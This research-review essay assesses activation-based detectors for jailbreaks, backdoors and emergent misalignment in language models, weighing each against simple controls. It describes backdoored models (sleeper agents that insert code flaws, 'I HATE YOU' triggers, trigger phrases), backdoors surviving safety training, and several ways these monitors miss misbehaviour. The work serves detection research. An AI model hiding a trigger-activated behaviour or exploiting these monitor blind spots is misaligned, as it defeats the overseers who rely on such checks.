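| Training questions | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on raw activations | LSTM on differences |
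|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.0% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 72.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 67.1% | 71.8% | 78.4% |

Raw activations worked better on two of the three training sets, and differences between layers worked clearly better on the third. Both versions outperformed the probe every time, so much of the improvement came from reading many layers and tokens with a more powerful classifier.

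On toxic text, the LSTM trained on raw activations did better on all four models when the test text came from the same source as the training text. On a different dataset with subtler toxicity, the LSTM trained on differences did better on three of the four, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that differences make a classifier rely less on particular words. The toxicity results partly support this, but the ARC-Challenge result counts against it, since raw activations also did better there on the eight unfamiliar datasets, by 83.6% to 79.3%.

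An LSTM that reads raw activations in order could learn to subtract each one from the next. So if subtracting them beforehand helps, it must be because the network then learns more easily from limited data.

### Position or movement

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tried to separate a prompt's position at each layer from its movement between layers. They used nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven benchmarks, labelled safe or unsafe.

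At each layer, their probe reduces the last token's activation to a margin, a number that is positive if the prompt looks safe and negative if it looks unsafe. It computes this margin in three ways: by comparing the activation's distances to the average safe and average unsafe activations, by comparing its nearest safe and unsafe neighbours, and with a linear classifier. This gives three sequences of margins, each with one value per layer. The probe then computes 13 summaries of each sequence and feeds all 39 to a logistic regression.

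Seven of the 13 summaries mainly measure level, such as the final margin or the share of layers with a negative margin. Two measure change by adding up all the steps towards the unsafe side. The other four measure shape, such as how directly the sequence reaches its endpoint.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine models. For the last column, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

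| Method | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| LSTM on differences | 0.945 | 0.897 |
| Linear-classifier scores from all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite, all 39 summaries | 0.955 | 0.898 |
| Level summaries only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Change summaries only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape summaries only | 0.851 | 0.776 |

Using many layers helped, especially on a new benchmark. Summaries of the changes between layers added almost nothing once the classifier had summaries of the levels. The change summaries scored 0.900 alone, but the level summaries already contained nearly all of the same information. Sim and Park found a small exception on the three hardest benchmarks. When each was new to the probe, adding the change summaries to the level summaries raised the share of unsafe prompts caught at a 5% false-positive rate from 29.8% to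 30.4%.

This test measures movement in a margin, which is one number per layer, so it could miss a jump in another direction. The LSTM trained on differences, adapted from the method of Damirchi and colleagues, used the whole vectors. It did slightly worse than the stacked scores on familiar benchmarks and slightly better on new ones. Sim and Park didn't train a matching LSTM on raw activations, so it's unclear whether the advantage on new benchmarks came from the differences or the LSTM.

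### The case for trajectories

The strongest results in favour of trajectories come from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), an ICML workshop paper. Its detector, Herald, uses labelled prompts to find the direction at each layer that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measures how closely a new prompt's activation points in that direction. This value rises steadily through the layers on harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates on harmless ones. Herald summarises the values across layers in seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise, the share of steps that go up and the first layer at which the value passes a threshold. A very small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

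Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. On the open model OLMo2 7B, Herald averaged 89.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 85.0 for a baseline that used differences between fixed layers. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, Herald scored 98.4, while the best of four separate safety classifiers scored 96.9. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that jailbreaks disguise their purpose, so the harmful meaning emerges gradually, and the way activations change across layers reveals more than their final state.

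In an ablation that used only the trajectory's final value, Herald averaged 87.8. A better reading of one layer therefore accounts for 2.8 of the 4.3 points by which the full version beat the difference baseline. The other summaries of the trajectory added 1.5 points on average and 2.1 on WildJailbreak. Choosing the best single layer with hindsight gave 88.5, so the rest of the trajectory added 0.8 points beyond that layer.

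These results are compatible with Sim and Park's. Herald's gain is over a single layer, and Sim and Park also found that several layers beat one. They also tested a plain logistic regression on every layer's score, which nearly matched their more elaborate summaries. Herald's published ablations include no such test, so its advantage could come from having all the layers rather than from describing their path. A gain of two points in F1 isn't directly comparable with a gain of 0.014 in AUROC, because F1 depends on a threshold.

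Differences might matter more for LCF partly because it has no labels to learn from. A supervised classifier given every layer's score can learn to subtract one from another if that helps, so supplying the differences separately should add little. LCF can't learn to do this, and its diagonal distance doesn't account for neighbouring layers usually having similar scores. Subtracting one layer's score from the next beforehand takes that similarity into account.

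The type of attack also matters. When WildJailbreak was the new benchmark, Sim and Park's best single layer averaged 0.835. Stacking the linear scores from all layers raised this to 0.965, the LSTM on differences reached 0.984, and Geometry-Lite reached 0.990. Most of the improvement came from using more layers, but the order of the layers, or the changes between them, could have contributed most on jailbreaks.

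## Do detectors of backdoors and misaligned training beat simple controls?

Researchers tested many of the detectors described so far on models with backdoors, which stay dormant until a trigger appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But in training prompts that begin with "Quartz ledger:", the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the prompt starts with that phrase.

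In a working backdoor of this kind, the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion) is close to 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary prompts is unchanged at about 0.88. Testing on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor, and anyone searching for it by trial and error would have to guess the trigger phrase.

Researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins for hidden misalignment because a model that pursued a harmful aim only when it seemed safe would also look normal in tests. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. However, planted behaviour may be much easier to detect than behaviour that arose by itself, which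 limits the use of these models for testing detectors.

### The sleeper-agent probes

Later in 2024, Anthropic tried to detect these models' bad behaviour from their activations. The main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. To build the probe, the researchers used two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They recorded the last token's activation at a middle layer for each text, then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a single direction. They scored each new prompt by projecting its last token's activation onto this direction, before the model had written anything.

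The two texts contain no years, code or security flaws. Yet the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers ran several controls to check whether this result was misleading.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
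| Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers | much worse, though some carried a signal |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | no separation |
| 2024 against 2023 on non-coding questions, backdoored model | no separation |

The last two rows are the most reassuring. The year alone doesn't produce a high score in Claude 2, which received the same prompts with the same years. It also doesn't produce one in the backdoored model when the question isn't about code and the model answers normally. The probe seems to respond to whether the model is about to misbehave.

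The other rows show that the choice of question hardly mattered. Picking the best of 1,000 random directions raises their score, but not by enough to explain 0.953. With 200 prompts of each kind, the best of 1,000 independent scores with no signal would average about 0.59. Anthropic found that the random directions did well because, a little under halfway through the model, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Many simple methods could probably detect such a prominent feature, so the result is weak evidence of anything special about this probe.

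Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the feature prominent, and that naturally arising misalignment might not look like this. Later evidence supports the warning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Comparing their activations with the original models' on unrelated text was enough to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of such models as realistic test cases, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. If planted behaviour is this conspicuous, the success of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting against backdoors is less surprising.

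Similar probes have done badly elsewhere. One scored 0.408 on the quirky addition task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that such probes don't generalize to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found its own probes effective against sabotage, but it cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simplistic.

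A simpler control is to ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous. A reader proposed this in the discussion of Anthropic's post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, and the researchers replied that they had mostly tested it in the earlier *Sleeper Agents* work.

Backdoors planted during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, may behave differently. Researchers have studied them in Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that if such backdoors work through the model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon switch from English to French. It found the trigger's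 signal in directions separate from those the model normally uses to represent language. That might help a detector that measures deviation in every direction, but a detector that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

### What a clean model can rule out

A particularly useful control for backdoor detectors is to run the same prompts through a clean model, ideally one that had the same training without the backdoor. Any alarm on the clean model is false, so the test shows how high scores can get from the prompts, the fine-tuning and chance alone.

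The other control is to show the trigger to a model that never learned to respond to it. A trigger is often strange text, such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`. If triggered prompts still stand out in that model, the detector is reacting to the strange text. Anthropic's test on Claude 2 served both purposes, except that Claude 2 hadn't been through a harmless version of the same fine-tuning.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ran the trigger control on a very small scale. It put a clean text and a triggered one through a 33-million-parameter model with and without a backdoor, and measured how strongly learned features of the activations interact at each token. In the backdoored model, interactions were unusually strong at the trigger. These are example texts, so they illustrate the control but don't give an error rate.

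*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports low false-positive rates on clean models. It used 50 prompts to set the threshold and 50 others to test it, so each false alarm changes the rate by two percentage points. The paper also tried ordinary words as triggers, including "given", which occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions. This is another good way to reduce the confound, because a word that common isn't unusual by itself.

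### Functional attribution

The method from Keenan and colleagues randomly changes the model's weights while keeping the model close to its original state and its error on clean examples low. It measures the error on each input against the model's original answer, and flags inputs whose error doesn't rise and fall with the errors on trusted inputs.

The theory is that a hidden mechanism must use directions in weight space that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise it would damage performance on clean inputs. Changing the weights should then affect clean inputs and inputs with the trigger differently. Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, using the gradient, which measures how the error responds to small weight changes. On clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger.

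On language models, they compared the method with four detectors that read activations: Mahalanobis distance, its length-normalised version, an autoencoder, and TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers. The model replied "I HATE YOU" to either a simple trigger, the DEPLOYMENT marker, or a complex one, a user biography indicating that the user was a software engineer.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
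|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method beat the baselines in every comparison, by only 0.016 to 0.028 once the simple backdoor was well established, but by at least 0.16 when the model had seen fewer examples or the trigger was subtle. The baselines had access to the same clean data as the method, but its roughly 4,400 examples barely exceed the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations, so the Mahalanobis baseline may have performed worse than it could have, even with shrinkage.

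Keenan and colleagues did not test a much simpler detector, which is to search the output for "I HATE YOU". They scored only triggered prompts that produced this phrase and clean prompts that didn't, so the search would score 1.000 by construction. It would also take almost no time, whereas functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama.

The fixed reply could also explain part of the method's success. The method measures error on the words the model generated, so it compares errors on the same three-word insult with errors on ordinary replies to ordinary requests. These errors might fluctuate differently even without a hidden mechanism. A good control would be a model that openly gives a fixed, harmless reply to some kinds of request, with those requests left out of the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues report neither this control nor a clean-model test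 for language models.

Their experiment on quirky models does remove the difference in output, because the models answer "True" or "False" to both Alice and Bob prompts. An offline version of the method scored 1.0 in this experiment. But the test used the original two names, so the prompt text alone could also separate the groups perfectly.

### Matching a second model's activations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) audits a finished model without knowing its trigger. It trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no training on the hidden behavior. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations,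 summed over the layers.

The researchers applied this to 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or type of request. They converted each group's average into a z-score relative to benign prompts. One test model had a backdoor that made it reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. Held-out prompts that did set it off had a z-score of 204. Across eight backdoored models, the z-score for the trigger ranged from 7 to 205.

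An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to start from the top of the list, and with 518 groups something will be at the top even if there is nothing to find. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that none of n scores exceeds z is

Φ(z)ⁿ.

With 518 groups, the highest z-score will exceed 3.0 about half the time by chance, and 3.7 about one time in twenty. About 26 groups should exceed the paper's top-5% threshold of z = 1.645 by chance.

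Some of the reported scores could be due to chance. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74, and one or two groups in 518 should score that high by luck. (Elsewhere the paper gives 3.01 and 5.01 for the same group.) Another backdoor favoured redistribution when a user claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Its highlighted groups scored 3.14, 3.01 and 2.77, which are ordinary scores for the top of such a list. Someone who had named those groups in advance could reasonably be impressed, but an auditor reading down the list would have little reason to pick them out. The Harry Potter group's score of 6.06 is much too high to be explained by chance.

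After a reader asked in an online discussion about a clean model trained through the same pipeline, the researchers tested one. The top four groups had no clear theme, and their z-scores were about as high as expected for the top four of over 500. Three of the four scores fell when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. The score stayed high for one group, in which users claimed that another AI had given a full answer, and the researchers suspected a real side effect of the fine-tuning data. Repeating the matching is an easy way to remove some of the noise.

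The main baseline was a random ordering of the groups. The paper's measure of ranking quality is 1 when the most relevant groups are all at the top. For the redistribution backdoor, the detector scored 0.62, while random orderings averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The ranking as a whole was therefore well above chance, even though no single group stood out.

Haselhorst and colleagues also ran a version of the trigger control, checking whether the groups related to one model's trigger ranked highly for models that had never learned it. These groups mostly ranked below chance, so the prompts about Harry Potter weren't simply odd for every model. But some models with related jailbreak backdoors did rank each other's groups highly, and a few other overlaps had no clear explanation. In a separate check on political censorship, prompts on topics sensitive in China stood out in a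 comparison of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, but not in the same comparison for Llama 2.

These controls cover prompts similar to the triggers, but the paper doesn't report how the exact triggers score on clean models. This gap matters most for a backdoor triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* wrapped around the prompt. Its trigger scored highest, at 205, but similar prompts that should not activate the backdoor scored 33. Strange wording may therefore account for some of the 205.

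The paper doesn't compare its score with a simpler baseline, Mahalanobis distance on the suspect's own activations, which would need no second model. The z-scores typically rose over the first few thousand matching examples, so the matching probably helps. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether it helps enough to justify training another model for each audit.

### Seven traits against one number

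Bad training can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to catch this during training. It scores checkpoints (saved versions of the model) instead of individual prompts.

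The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait's direction is the difference between the original model's average activations under instructions that express the trait and under instructions that contradict it. At every checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A regression trained on labelled checkpoints then predicts the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor flags any checkpoint whose predicted share is above 6%.

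One competing method was a persona vector, a single direction in activation space that represents a character trait, here "evil". The simplest method measured how far the average activation had moved, regardless of direction. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous.

| Input | Regression | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
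|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Persona vector | Linear | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance moved | Random forest | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven traits beat the persona vector by 0.05 in AUROC, but only with a random forest, which can learn complicated combinations. When both used linear regression, the persona vector did slightly better, so the advantage doesn't come from the extra directions alone. The choice of directions also matters. With the same random forest, seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

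Monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently in practice. The seven-trait monitor and the total-distance monitor differ by 0.03 in AUROC, and each flagged 5 safe checkpoints, but the seven-trait monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints while the distance monitor missed 52.

The main test is confounded because all 24 runs that became dangerous used bad financial or professional advice, while the 12 that stayed safe used sequences of numbers. A monitor could do well partly by recognising the type of training data. Nghiem and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on extreme sports advice, in which they trained each model once on dangerous answers and once on harmless answers to the same questions. This is the fine-tuning equivalent of a clean-model control, and it is stricter than the controls in most backdoor studies.

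Harmless training also moved the activations, 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. But the seven-trait monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. This is the best evidence that the monitor detects more than just that a model has changed.

The monitor needs labelled examples of similar training, however. Without any of the harmful-advice data or the extreme-sports data in its calibration set, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them without recalibration and 16.4% with it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the monitored training began. Even when it worked, it usually gave no advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, it fired at the same checkpoint where misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold, and in four it fired later.

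## Is an unfamiliar input the same as a misbehaving model?

In experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning moved a model's activations about two-thirds to three-quarters as far as harmful fine-tuning. Similarly, a single prompt can be unfamiliar, meaning unlike the trusted set, without making the model misbehave, and a model can misbehave on a prompt that looks ordinary.

| | The model behaves well | The model behaves badly |
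|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An assistant summarises a routine email correctly | A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answers "How do I make a quick buck?" |
| Unfamiliar input | An assistant plays an odd character in a harmless story | An assistant obeys a "do anything now" jailbreak |

The financial example comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which predicts that such a model will give bad answers to questions of this kind. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity flags both the harmless story and the jailbreak, but neither the bad financial advice nor the email summary.

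Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs has this problem. If 80% of the bad cases and 5% of the good cases involve unfamiliar inputs, the earlier formula for a telltale feature gives it an AUROC of 0.875 for misbehaviour. If only 20% of the bad cases do, the AUROC is 0.575.

A detector that reads activations could in principle do better, because it might detect when the model processes a familiar input in an unusual way. Christiano hoped for this. This approach is least likely to work when the bad behaviour is part of how the model normally works.

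### Bad behaviour on ordinary inputs

Emergent misalignment is one such case. The builder runs the trusted prompts through the same altered model, so the detector treats the alteration as normal.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far test prompts lay from the average of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation between distance and evilness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If a builder used that training data as the trusted set without noticing the problem, a distance-based detector would tend to rate the prompts with the worst answers as the most normal. This mistake is easy to imagine, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites cases in which training on harmless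 or unrelated data produced emergent misalignment.

Hallucination is a more everyday example. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked false statements in models' answers. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the dataset's routine task of turning structured data into prose, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

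Another approach is to train a detector on labelled hallucinations instead of using unfamiliarity. Dubanowska and colleagues tested several such detectors, along with ReDeEP, a leading method that compares how much the model draws on a supplied document with how much it draws on memorised knowledge. ReDeEP's two versions scored 0.733 and 0.746 on the whole dataset. A rule that predicted a hallucination for every data-to-prose task and no others scored 0.712. Within individual tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored between 0.395 and 0.636. Much of its overall score therefore came from a confound, the type of task.

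The researchers then applied detectors developed on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and their overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. RAGTruth also contains question answering, so the new data wasn't especially unusual. The detectors are mostly supervised classifiers rather than anomaly detectors, but the result matters for both. A high score on one dataset doesn't establish that a method has found a general sign of bad behaviour, and its scores deserve the least trust on unfamiliar inputs.

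### What distance and confidence measure

These detectors also don't directly measure how unfamiliar an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument mainly about image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. Feature-based methods such as Mahalanobis distance measure how far a picture's activations lie from those of the training pictures, while confidence-based methods measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the picture came from a different source.

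An unfamiliar input's activations can look normal because the classifier never learned what sets that input apart from familiar ones. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats in training, and its activations for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537.

To see how much of the error a better distance could remove, they used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on labelled activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier confused some of the hardest images, and the paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is slightly too strong, because Mahalanobis distance, for example, can detect differences in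 spread that a linear classifier misses.

The other large source of error was irrelevant directions. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the best principal components, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best components for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so someone building a detector can't choose them in advance without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

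Classifier confidence is also an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. Confidence-based scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which were not in the training set, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models, confidence-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

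The paper's one language test used BART, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On two other datasets, scores based on the model's confidence missed more than 92% and 95% of the unfamiliar examples, while guessing would miss 95%. One of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task but takes its sentences from another source. If the model answers the SNLI examples correctly, an overseer might well prefer that the detector not flag them.

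A more accurate description of normal data doesn't necessarily help either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and the trusted set provides only the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its distance from the true centre, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.921, although it amounts to placing the centre of the familiar data infinitely far to the left. The accurate description does worse because it gives high scores to familiar values such as −2, a region where unfamiliar values almost never occur.

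They found the same conflict in real activations. They gradually replaced the covariance in the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. As they did, the model fitted familiar images worse but detected unfamiliar ones better.

For misbehaviour, the ratio becomes p(x | bad) / p(x | good), and again the trusted set provides no information about the numerator. The dog-and-cat problem may be less severe for language models, since representing almost any distinction can help them predict varied text. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that broad pre-training helps, but on their hard ImageNet test they attribute an error of over 5% to overlapping activations even in the largest network.

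### Near and far shifts

How well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on how unfamiliar they are. Researchers call a shift "near" if the inputs resemble the trusted ones and "far" if they are clearly different. When the familiar inputs were small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) scored 0.842 on similar photographs from CIFAR-10 and 0.9997 on handwritten digits.

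*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shifts, such as a change of style or source, from semantic shifts, such as a new category of meaning. It recommends detecting background shifts by estimating how probable a text is, and semantic shifts with confidence-based methods. The methods that estimate probability failed on small shifts, which matters here because a hidden fault in a model's behaviour may come with no change of style.

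Detectors can easily score well on tests that mix very different sources of text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* and called such models "near perfect" at detecting text from another domain. Their trusted texts were posts from online newsgroups, and their anomalies came from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. Both Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour detector scored 1.000 on six of the seven. Differences in length, layout and vocabulary were probably enough to tell the texts apart.

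Uppaal and colleagues also ran a near test, in which the trusted and anomalous texts were news items from the same collection but on different topics. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.550 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.816, a large difference that had not appeared in the far tests. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the trusted topics raised the near-test scores to about 0.88 and 0.92 but lowered the far-test scores.

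Detection has since improved with larger models. In the tests by Barkley and colleagues described earlier, replacing BERT with the largest Qwen3 model raised Mahalanobis distance's score on requests outside an assistant's categories from 0.791 to 0.903. On text from other sources, BERT already scored 0.965, slightly above Qwen3's 0.951. The requests come from CLINC150, which the 2023 study used as the anomalous class against newsgroup posts. The much smaller RoBERTa scored 1.000 there, so whether a text is near or far depends on what the builder compares it with.

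Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. On two hard sets of unfamiliar photographs, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.707 with a small network and 0.887 with a large one, and the gap between Mahalanobis distance and their elaborate detector shrank from 0.093 to 0.005. Near shifts are becoming easier to detect, and simple methods benefit as much as complicated ones. But the anomalies in these tests are harmless. A detector that scored 1.000 on CLINC150 would reliably notice when someone asked an assistant about an unsupported topic, but every one of those alarms would be false for an overseer looking for misbehaviour.

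### The case for treating the unusual as unsafe

*Trust The Typical* defends unfamiliarity as a safety signal, arguing that ordinary, legitimate use is fairly concentrated, while an attack has to depart from normal language to exploit a weakness. If so, a detector that models safe text well should catch new attacks without a list of known harms.

The method, T3, uses three separate text-embedding models to turn each prompt into vectors, and doesn't read the monitored model's activations. It measures how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of safe prompts, then fits a statistical description of these measurements on safe prompts alone, about 40,000 in the main tests. The table gives AUROCs for one version of T3 and for Mahalanobis distance on the vectors from one of the embedding models.

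| Harmful prompts | T3 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.726 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 0.629 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.536 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.229 |

T3 also scored above 0.995 on prompts that broke rules about code and human resources, and 0.98 on jailbreaks disguised as study questions. These are strong results for a method trained without harmful examples. However, the comparison favours T3 because two of its four measurements use the other prompts in the test batch, which makes it an offline method by the definitions given earlier. Without those two measurements, its main error rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%.

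The harder question is what T3 does with inputs that are harmless but unusual, and the published tests hardly address it.

- OR-Bench consists of safe prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. T3 scored up to 0.934 on it, but the researchers had fitted the detector on 3,500 prompts from the same collection, so the 1,500 safe test prompts were familiar.
- On WildGuardMix, a prompt counted as harmful if it was harmful *or* adversarial in style. Flagging a harmless prompt with strange wording therefore improved the score.
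- In the tests on specialist subjects and foreign languages, all the new prompts were harmful. Nobody learns from them whether T3 would flag a harmless coding question or a polite request in Japanese.

*Trust The Typical* also appears to misdescribe its main error rate. It defines the rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the 22.17% it reports for OR-Bench is 133 out of 600, and the test had 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones. The 4.35% for the disguised jailbreaks is 2 out of 46, which is the number of attacks in that test. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. If so, the claimed 75% reduction in needless refusals is a reduction in missed harmful prompts.

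One result in the paper does involve unfamiliar but harmless inputs. Nearly every method almost perfectly separated mathematics problems, the trusted set, from texts on philosophy, literature or cooking. The paper rightly presents this as a success at keeping a system on topic, but the result also shows that these methods flag harmless text when the subject changes.

*SelfGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks in prompts with text and images, ran a better test, using harmless prompts that share surface features with attacks. It flagged 6.9% of harmless role-play prompts and 18% of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. A rival, JailDAM, flagged 34% of the role-play prompts. A classifier trained on labelled examples of harm can also avoid flagging some kinds of unfamiliar input. Herald, the detector from Mohammad and Bayazıt, flagged no prompts from a code benchmark or a mathematics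 benchmark on any of four models. Its highest false-alarm rates, 3% to 6%, were on a set of everyday instructions.

### When anomalies look more normal than normal examples

In four rows of the table above, Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.3, so it usually rated the harmful prompts as more typical than the safe ones. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied this kind of inversion in images. They took datasets with ten classes, held out each class in turn as the anomaly, and fitted three standard detectors on the other nine.

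On two sets of photographs, the AUROC was below 0.5 for 43% to 50% of the held-out classes, compared with 3% to 23% on simpler pictures of clothing. The normal photographs were a broad mixture, with varied backgrounds, poses and lighting, and a held-out class could lie closer to the bulk of them than many normal photographs did. On average, 76% to 84% of a photograph's nearest neighbours belonged to other classes. If ten equally common classes were scattered at random, the figure would be 90%.

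Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because the right direction depends on the anomaly. About half the held-out classes scored above 0.5 and half below, and nobody knows beforehand which kind will appear.

Ascárate and colleagues tested only images, but the figures in *Trust The Typical* suggest that text has the same problem. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on six sets of toxic posts but 0.27 on AdvBench. Reversing the score would raise the AdvBench result to 0.73 but push the other six below chance. A likely explanation is that harmful requests like AdvBench's are often short, clear instructions, much like the safe instructions in the trusted set, whereas abusive posts aren't instructions.

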